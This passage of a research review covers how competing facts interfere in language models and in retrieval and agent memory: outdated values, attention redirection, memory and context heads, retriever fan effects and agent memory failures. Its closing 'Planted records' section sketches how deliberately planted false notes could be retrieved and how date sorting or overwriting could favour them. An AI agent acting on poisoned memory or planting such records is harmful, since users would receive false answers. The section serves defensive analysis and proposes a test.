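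The errors could also develop after the update. In 39 of 121 failures in Pythia 160M, the model favored the old value immediately after the update. In the other 82, it came to favor the old value only after reading more text. Copying in the right key for the update prevented 93% of errors when the question came immediately afterward, but 9% when the rest of the conversation came first, including a later mention of the old value. Later text can therefore undo a correction. The larger models that Guo and colleagues tested this way made too few errors to analyze, so the result may apply only to very small models.

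### A true reminder of an old value

The later mentions are relevant to manipulation because they can be true. In half of the 1,200 conversations, the user remarked near the end that they were still thinking about an old preference. Qwen gave an old value in 84.8% of these conversations and in 14.5% of the rest. But a reader could take the remark as a change of mind, which would make the old value a reasonable answer.

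Guo and colleagues therefore rewrote the remark to say plainly that the value was an earlier choice and no longer current. Old-value answers dropped to 25.5%, compared with 17.0% when neutral text replaced the remark, so the true reminder still made old values more likely. About 62% of answers were correct either way, so the reminder mainly changed which mistakes the model made.

The reminder's position had a clearer effect. The researchers made 600 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contained the same true reminder, but it appeared well before the question in one and close to it in the other. The question explicitly asked for the latest update. Moving the reminder closer raised the share of questions Qwen answered with the old value from 14.8% to 36.7% and lowered its accuracy from 58.8% to 46.7%. Both versions had the same number of rivals, and neither contained false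 or ambiguous statements. This is good evidence that true text can make a model answer wrongly by making a rival more prominent.

This evidence is also about a weak model. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, never gave an old value in either version. In a more varied set of conversations that used both placements of the reminder, the closer placement raised Qwen's rate of old-value answers by 6.1 points but did not raise the rate for Llama 3.1 8B or GPT-4o.

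### Redirecting attention

If misdirected attention causes the errors, redirecting it should correct them. In selected heads, Guo and colleagues added a number β to the attention scores of the current value and subtracted it from the scores of the old values. This multiplies the ratio of the current value's attention to each old value's by e^(2β). In the example with ten old values and a lead of 2, a β of 1 would raise the current value's share of attention from 0.42 to 0.85.

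The researchers adjusted β for each conversation in the first five models below and used one fixed β per model in the last two. The table also shows the results when they left attention unchanged and inserted a reminder of the current value before the question.

| Model | Correct at first | Attention redirected | Reminder instead | Old-value errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.5% | 95.2% | 99.3% | 678 of 711 |
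| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.7% | 93.1% | 68.9% | 514 of 541 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.7% | 88.6% | 65.4% | 395 of 467 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.4% | 81.4% | 98.4% | 564 of 674 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.1% | 91.9% | 82.8% | 407 of 455 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 68.9% | 88.0% | 208 of 487 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.5% | 41.7% | 98.5% | 13 of 491 |

Across the five models with an adjustable β, redirection corrected 90% of old-value errors and left at least 98% of correct answers intact. Redirecting attention to random positions had almost no effect, and redirecting it in random heads mostly lowered accuracy. Redirection worked well in Llama 3.1 8B even though the model's attention hardly differed between right and wrong answers, so an intervention can control the answer without reversing whatever caused the error.

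The method almost completely failed on Qwen2.5-14B. The cause may be the fixed β or the choice of heads, which the researchers selected differently for that model, or attention may matter less there. Redirection is also not yet a practical remedy, because it depends on a program that reads the conversation and works out which value is current, and such a program could answer the question itself.

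Xie (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, proposes that the model itself learn to recognize outdated entries. The idea comes from theories that sleep protects memory by weakening some connections in the brain. A small added network gives each entry in the context a retention score *r* between 0 and 1, and the system adds 5 ln(*r*) to that entry's attention score. An *r* of 0.01 lowers the attention score by 23, which leaves the entry with almost no attention. Xie trained a tiny model with this design, with 793,000 parameters in its main part, on artificial streams of updates to one item. The model returned the latest value 99.5% of the time after five updates and 97.0% after ten, but only 73.5% after fifteen and 16.5% after thirty.

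Xie compares this with ordinary models of the same size, which stayed below about 18% throughout. The comparison is weak because the standard version had barely learned the task, getting only 8% right even when the item had a single value. Xie suggests that the method fails on long streams partly because a little attention leaks to each of the 29 old values. That is hard to believe if the method takes 23 points off each one, which cuts its weight by a factor of ten billion. Xie's other explanation, that the added network failed to mark some old values as outdated, is more likely.

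### Where stronger models still fail

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 failed on most of the long warehouse and software logs, but both got all 40 questions right when the prompt listed the final state. In nine of its 22 failures, Opus reached the length limit without giving an answer, so it was right in 18 of the 31 responses it completed.

These failures are poor evidence of interference. Each log records 16 items moving among 16 places, and the contents of each place change hundreds of times, so almost any wrong item Opus named would once have been in the right place. This was true of all 13 of its wrong answers. In one written solution, Opus correctly traced the contents of a place back through 210 changes and then made a slip, which can happen in any long calculation without interference from an old value.

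Operations that don't affect the answer seem to make the calculation harder. In a small pilot, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on all four full logs, but it answered all four correctly when Guo and colleagues marked the irrelevant operations as cancelled. Those operations may have competed with the relevant ones, or the model may have made mistakes while sorting through them. The weights of both models are private, so outside researchers cannot look for the shift in attention found in Qwen.

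### When a question has several right answers

These rivals were all in the context, but facts in the weights also become active together, at least when they answer the same question. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B name three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They analyzed only the lists in which all three answers were correct, and converted each layer's contribution into scores for words.

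In the middle layers, attention copies the name of the country or person to the position where the next answer will go. The feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, then raise the scores of all three answers, including any that the model has already given. From about layer 28 of 32, attention to the earlier answers lowers their scores, and the feed-forward layers lower them further. If a model had just listed Leeds as a town where Nora Feld has lived, it would raise the scores of both Leeds and Cork and then lower the score of Leeds.

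To check that the name and the earlier answers matter, Yan and Jia added noise to the hidden states of one or the other, then restored the original values in one part of the model at a time. In both cases, restoring the most important parts raised the probability of the next answer by about 0.55 or more. The earlier answers help the model recall new answers as well as avoid repeating earlier ones.

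This suppression is closer to how people avoid repeating items while reciting a list than to retrieval-induced forgetting. It does share something with retrieval-induced forgetting, in that a cue activates several items and the system suppresses some of them so that it can produce one. But when people retrieve an item, the related items they didn't retrieve become harder to recall, whereas the model suppresses the item it has already retrieved and favors the others. The model's suppression also depends on the earlier answer being in the text, so it ends with the conversation.

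Interference among stored facts would require several facts to be activated together, which Yan and Jia could observe directly. But the activated facts were all correct answers to the question, so their experiment leaves open whether asking where Nora Feld lives would also activate the town where she works. They also excluded every list that contained a mistake, so their results cannot show how often a model wrongly outputs a competing answer it has promoted.

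### Heads that favor memory or context

When the context contradicts a stored fact, the stored answer and the answer in the context may depend on different attention heads. Yu and colleagues looked for such heads among the 384 in Pythia 1.4B. For each head, they calculated how much its output raised the score of the stored capital, such as Warsaw, compared with the false capital in the prompt, such as London. They found a memory head that consistently favored the stored answer and an in-context head that favored the one in the prompt.

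Multiplying the memory head's values by −0.7 made the model give the false capital in 88% of cases and the stored one in 4%. The negative factor reverses the head's effect, so the head makes Warsaw less likely, whereas silencing it would only remove its contribution. The result shows that this head can decide the answer, but it is weaker evidence that the model normally settles the conflict there. Making the model give the stored answer was harder, and scaling the heads worked less well for other kinds of fact.

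*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) extends the idea from single heads to groups. It ranks all heads by their importance for each answer and labels the top 5% as memory heads or context heads. According to the paper, the conflict arises where the two groups send inconsistent information to the prompt's last token.

The division between memory heads and other heads changes with the prompt. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) removed heads from a Gemma model with about 2 billion parameters. They used prompts containing either a one-sentence contradiction or a longer passage that argued for the false answer. With one-sentence contradictions, removing the four heads with the largest increases raised the probability of the context's answer by 0.11 to 0.18. With the longer passages, removing two of the same four heads lowered it by 0.13 and 0.17.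 A head's effect therefore depends on what earlier layers pass to it, and "memory head" describes only what a head does in one kind of prompt.

The effects of changing several heads do not simply add up either. With the longer passages, the model gave the stored answer a probability of 0.03. Intervening on the best single component raised this to 0.12, and on the best three to 0.24, but on the best ten only to 0.14. Changing an early head alters the input of later ones, which may then respond differently.

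Li and colleagues try to get around this by running the model twice. They first use four examples to select heads that push in the desired direction in every type of conflict. They record what those heads produce in a normal first run, then add a scaled copy of it in the second, so that one intervention does not distort the signal used for the next. Across six small models, this beat the older methods in most tests. It could steer models toward either the stored answer or the one in the context, but someone still has to decide which to trust.

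Heads that deal only with the context also differ by task. Guo and colleagues ranked the heads in Qwen2.5-7B twice, first by how often they copied a value that appeared once, then by how well they picked out the latest of several values. The two rankings were unrelated, although a few heads were near the top of both. A model may be very good at finding a fact in a document but poor at choosing among versions of it.

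### Context that changes which answers compete

A prompt can also influence recall without supplying an answer, by changing which stored answers are in the running. Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, describe this as a memory in which every candidate's score has two parts:

score = similarity to the question + λ × support from the context

The constant λ sets how much the context counts. The memory retrieves the target with a probability of at least 1 − ε if the target's total lead over its closest rival is at least

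(1/β) ln( (*N* − 1)(1 − ε) / ε )

where *N* is the number of candidates and β, which is unrelated to the β above, sets how sharply the memory prefers higher scores. With ten rivals and β equal to 1, a 95% chance requires a lead of 5.2. If the question alone gives the target a lead of 2, as in the earlier example, the context has to add another 3.2. The arithmetic also works against the target. A context that favors one rival by 3 turns the lead of 2 into a deficit of 1.

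Choraria and colleagues tested a simplified version in Llama 3 8B. They recorded hidden states for questions with and without a few worked examples, and averaged the difference to get a general signal from the examples. They then added this signal to the hidden states of questions without examples. With the best of the many combinations of layers and strengths they tried, the model classified statements as positive or negative with about 86% accuracy, compared with about 95% for real examples and roughly 50% for guessing. In the unmodified model, examples also concentrated the probability on the permitted labels in the later layers.

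For questions such as "What is the capital of France?", a signal from correct examples strengthened the right answer, while a signal from deliberately wrong examples shifted probability to competing answers. Niu and colleagues similarly found that false statements about one country promoted wrong answers about another. Both results suggest that a context can weaken a stored fact without contradicting it, by favoring a class of answers.

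The theory explains such effects more convincingly than it describes Llama. To apply it, Choraria and colleagues had to leave out two of its main features, the direct competition between candidates and the feedback from recall to context. They tested only one-token answers and did not vary how many facts the model had learned about each subject. In their formula, the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so the same misleading context should change more answers when a cue has more candidates. This could be tested in open models.

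## Evidence from document retrieval and agent memory

A system that answers from a large collection of documents usually searches the collection first and gives the model only the results, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, often keep notes from earlier conversations and search them in the same way. Facts can then interfere with each other both during the search and when the model reads the results.

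### How the search works

A program splits the documents into passages, and a second model turns each passage and the question into vectors, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system then gives the language model the few passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. The older method, keyword search, scores passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight.

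Attention gives every earlier position at least a little weight, but a search drops everything below its cutoff. Suppose an agent has ten notes about Nora Feld, and its search passes the three highest-scoring ones to the model. If the question is where she lives, notes about her childhood in Cork, her job in Hull and an old flat in York might score 0.80, 0.78 and 0.77, while a note that she "moved to Leeds in March" scores 0.76. The model would not receive the note about Leeds. If the agent had only three notes about her, the model would receive all of them.

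### People and three retrievers

In *The Interference Gap*, Guo and colleagues compare this kind of search with human memory. They assume that every stored sentence matches the cue to some degree, that these match scores vary with standard deviation σ, and that the target's average score falls with the logarithm of the fan, *f*, as in ACT-R. Their formula therefore subtracts (*a*/σ) ln(*f*) from d′, which measures how distinguishable the target is from competing sentences. Accuracy falls faster as the fan grows when *a*/σ is larger. In a yes-or-no test, a d′ of 2 corresponds to about 84% correct and a d′ of 1 to about 69%.

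The table compares people with Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), a standard system that represents each passage as one vector. The 112 participants spent five seconds studying each of 60 sentences that placed people in locations, then judged 120 sentences as old or new. The retrievers searched for 200 names at each fan, and a search succeeded if it ranked the target sentence first.

| Fan | People | DPR |
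|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.2% | 94.1% |
| 2 | 82.4% | 76.3% |
| 4 | 71.8% | 58.2% |
| 8 | Not tested | 44.7% |

The fitted *a*/σ was 0.41 for people and 0.67 for DPR. It was 0.53 for ColBERTv2, which compares texts in finer detail, and 0.44 for HippoRAG, which links the people and things in its documents into a graph. Only the difference between people and DPR is statistically clear. DPR's false alarm rate rose from 12.4% with dissimilar competitors to 41.3% with similar ones, a much larger increase than in people.

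However, the two tasks were different. People saw a whole sentence, including the place, and could get half the answers right by guessing. The retrievers got only a name, which doesn't indicate which of several facts is wanted. If four sentences match a name equally well, the target should rank first a quarter of the time. DPR ranked it first 58% of the time, so the targets must have differed from the other sentences in some way that the paper doesn't explain.

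The fitted values are also hard to reconcile with the data. The d′ values reported for people fall from 2.84 at a fan of 1 to 1.67 at a fan of 4. This is a drop of 0.84 per unit of ln(*f*), about twice the fitted 0.41. The experiment is reasonable evidence that both people and search systems perform worse with a larger fan, but it does not reliably measure how much better people cope.

### Is interference unavoidable?

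Ray Barman and colleagues offer a proof that any memory searched by meaning will suffer interference as it grows. They assume that the memory ranks items by their similarity to the query, and that the space of meanings has a limited number of useful dimensions, so every item has some chance of acquiring close neighbors. They also assume that new items keep arriving without limit. The probability that an old item remains retrievable is then

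*R* = e^(−μΛ)

where μ is the chance that a new item lands close enough to compete and Λ is the expected number of new items. If one new item in 1,000 is close enough, *R* is 37% after 1,000 new items and 0.7% after 5,000.

This formula gives the chance that no close rival has arrived. The theorem therefore treats an item as forgotten once it has one close rival, but a real system might still rank the item first or return both. Ray Barman and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem shows that interference exists but not how large it is.

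The theorem also covers false recall. Suppose a memory system accepts every item that scores above a cutoff, and the unstudied word "needle" lies between the studied words "thread", "pin" and "sewing" in the space of meanings. In the simplest case, the score for "needle" is a weighted average of the studied words' scores, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. Any cutoff that accepts all three studied words then accepts "needle" too. A system can avoid this error by checking an exact record of what it stored, but such a system falls outside the theorem's assumptions.

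The researchers also tested several kinds of memory. Their vector store searched by similarity, their graph store followed links between similar items, and their keyword store matched words and then used a language model to re-rank the results. The forgetting exponent in the table measures how fast accuracy falls as a memory ages. An exponent of 0.44 means that accuracy drops to 36% of its earlier level when the memory becomes ten times as old.

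| Store | Forgetting exponent | False recall of related words |
|---|---|---|
| Vector | 0.440 | 58.3% |
| Graph | 0.478 | 20.8% |
| Keyword | 0.000 | 0% |

The exponents for the vector and graph stores come from tests with 10,000 competing items. Without competitors, the vector store's exponent was below 0.01, so the competitors caused nearly all the forgetting. The exact value of 0.440 is less informative because the researchers had tuned the simulated decay to match their earlier study.

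Keyword search showed no interference in these tests, but it doesn't search by meaning. It agreed with similarity search on only 15.5% of queries, though that figure doesn't measure how often its results were useful, so the practical loss could be smaller than the figure suggests. Making all the vectors unrelated to one another also removed interference, but it reduced the accuracy of searching for similar items to zero. A milder remedy, merging the stored items into 2,500 clusters, lowered the exponent to 0.163 and kept accuracy at 92.8%. The researchers note that most working systems combine keyword and similarity search, but they did not test such systems.

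They conclude that AI memory needs new designs and not just larger models. They work at Sentra and declare a financial interest in Dynamis Labs, which hosts the project's code. Either company might benefit from that conclusion, though they don't say in the paper what either company sells.

### Old and current versions of a fact

Keyword search can also return the wrong fact when competing facts share the question's words. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) collected 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rode for, and reported results for 468 of them. When the question asked for the current value, similarity search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time, and keyword search did so 59% of the time. Each fact had about two values on average, so both methods performed roughly at chance. In the Sagan example, every version contains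 his name, and the question gives no reason to prefer one team to another.

Outdated versions of a fact can reduce a model's accuracy even when the current version is retrieved first. Murshed compared two memories that returned the same statement in first place for all 468 questions. One had deleted the outdated versions, while the other had kept them, so they could appear further down the results. When no dates were shown, keeping the outdated versions lowered accuracy by 29.5 percentage points in one of the two language models that read the results and by 65.6 points in the other. Some of this loss occurred because a model can't tell which version is current without dates.

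In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) numbered the statements in each context and told the models that a higher number replaces a lower one. For each of 74 questions, they first gave the current fact with three unrelated statements, then replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated fact. Accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 new errors, the models gave the outdated value. The number of statements and the correct fact stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that a single similar, competing statement can cause errors.

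The outdated facts in this test may have interfered unusually strongly, however, because they were often true while the "current" ones were invented. For example, a model had to answer that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro* after an earlier statement had correctly named Pierre Beaumarchais. Both models answered "Kyd" when the context did not mention Beaumarchais, so stored knowledge alone was not enough to cause the error, but it may have strengthened the effect of the earlier statement.

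When Poikarayil and colleagues increased the amount of retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens in a related test, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy dropped from 45% to 32%, although the current fact was always included. The 64-token selection already contained both the old and current versions of every fact that had changed, so the additional statements must have lowered accuracy further.

### Errors in agent memory systems

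Agent memory systems can fail at more points, because many of them also use a language model to write and revise the notes. In *MEMTRACE*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran four systems on questions about long conversations and collected 1,514 errors: 467 from a plain retrieval system, 466 from Mem0, 302 from EverMemOS and 279 from a system that puts as much of the conversation as it can into the context. Annotators traced 160 of these errors, 40 per system, to the earliest step that caused the wrong answer. The three systems that search often failed to find the right note, partly because each returned only ten notes. All four systems also gave some wrong answers when the right information was in the context.

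Mem0's search showed two patterns that look like interference. It tended to rank general notes about a person or topic above the specific note that held the answer. For example, it ranked vaguer notes about vehicles and motivation above a note that Calvin had just got a Ferrari. It also, in one case, returned an old count of 27 bird species and left out the updated count of 32.

Deng and colleagues don't report how often either pattern occurred. Their examples come from a summary that GPT-5.4 wrote from automatic diagnoses, which can be wrong. When the diagnostic program ran on GPT-5.4, it identified the right type of error in 70% of the hand-labeled Mem0 cases and the exact faulty step in 59%.

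*MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does give frequencies for the causes of wrong answers to questions whose answers were in the conversation. It traced 63.8% of these errors to the search step. In 55.6%, notes of an unsuitable kind had crowded out the right evidence. For example, a note that a friend's headache improved after taking ibuprofen might outrank a warning that ibuprofen can trigger asthma symptoms. A language model assigned the detailed error labels, and people agreed with 93% of those they checked. These figures show that competition between notes is common, but the analysis doesn't relate errors to the number of notes about each person.

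All of these results come from laboratory tests, even when the tests involved software that people use. Language models wrote the conversations in *MEMTRACE*, and Murshed used templates to turn real facts into sentences. None of these studies followed a memory system in everyday use. Error rates there may be quite different, because people might repeat important facts, which would reduce errors, or build up years of similar notes, which would probably increase them.

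### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to sort the results by date. When Murshed put the newer of the top two results first, the current version came first for 92.5% of questions, up from 46.4% with similarity search alone. But both versions still appeared among the top five results for 97% of questions, and one of the two language models answered less accurately with the sorted results than with the unsorted ones.

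Overwriting the old version works better if the system can identify when two statements describe the same fact. A method that looked for the subject's full name ranked the current version first for 97.2% of questions and never returned an old and a current version together in the top five. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, that share fell to 16.9%. Approximate name matching raised it to 71.4%.

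Overwriting can also destroy facts that are still correct. According to the summary in *MEMTRACE*, Mem0 had a note that Dave went to a car show "last weekend". After he mentioned visiting a different show, Mem0 changed the note to "last Friday", so its memory recorded only one of the two visits.

A stricter approach gives every fact an exact address made from its subject and relation, such as a patient's name and "tumor size". In *Attention Is Not Retention*, Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026) tested this on 16,309 facts from Wikipedia. Looking up the address found the right fact every time, compared with 45.7% of the time for similarity search. The perfect score depended on starting from the correct address, which a working system would have to derive from ordinary language. When Zahn and colleagues had language models extract facts from text, the models named the same relation consistently only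 40% to 70% of the time.

Ha and colleagues' memory system keeps facts, events and instructions in separate stores so that an event can't overwrite a fact. Separating the stores alone reduced accuracy on one set of questions from 76.3% to 69.7%, probably because it split up related evidence. Accuracy rose to 79.4% once the system chose which stores to search and followed links between notes. Saving ten notes took nearly 18 seconds on average, compared with less than 1.5 seconds for each of the five competing systems.

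Other work checks the notes themselves. *STALE* (2026) reports that performance improves substantially if the system identifies which old notes a new note invalidates when it saves the new note. It also reports that a model can recognize a note as outdated and still fail to act on the update. *When to Forget* (2026) scores each note by whether the tasks that used it succeeded. In a simulation, an outdated note's score fell to 0.17 while the others stayed between 0.73 and 0.77. One of those high scores belonged to a note that the search had merely returned alongside a useful one, so a high score doesn't prove that a note is correct.

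### Planted records

None of these experiments tested deliberately planted false records. Similarity search doesn't measure truth, so a false note worded like the correct one would be just as likely to be retrieved. The results with outdated facts suggest that one such note could change some answers.

Some safeguards against outdated notes could make planted ones more dangerous. Sorting by date would favor a false note with a recent date, and overwriting could delete the true note. Zahn and colleagues' design can record where each fact came from and keep its earlier values, which would let a system reject an untrusted change or undo it later. Scoring memories by their results would probably expose a false note only after it had caused several failures.

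It is also unclear whether a planted note would do more harm when there are many true notes about the same person. If the search returns a fixed number of notes, additional notes about Nora Feld could push out her real address, but they could equally push out the false one. Researchers could test this by planting the same false note among different numbers of true ones and recording separately what the search returned and what the model answered.
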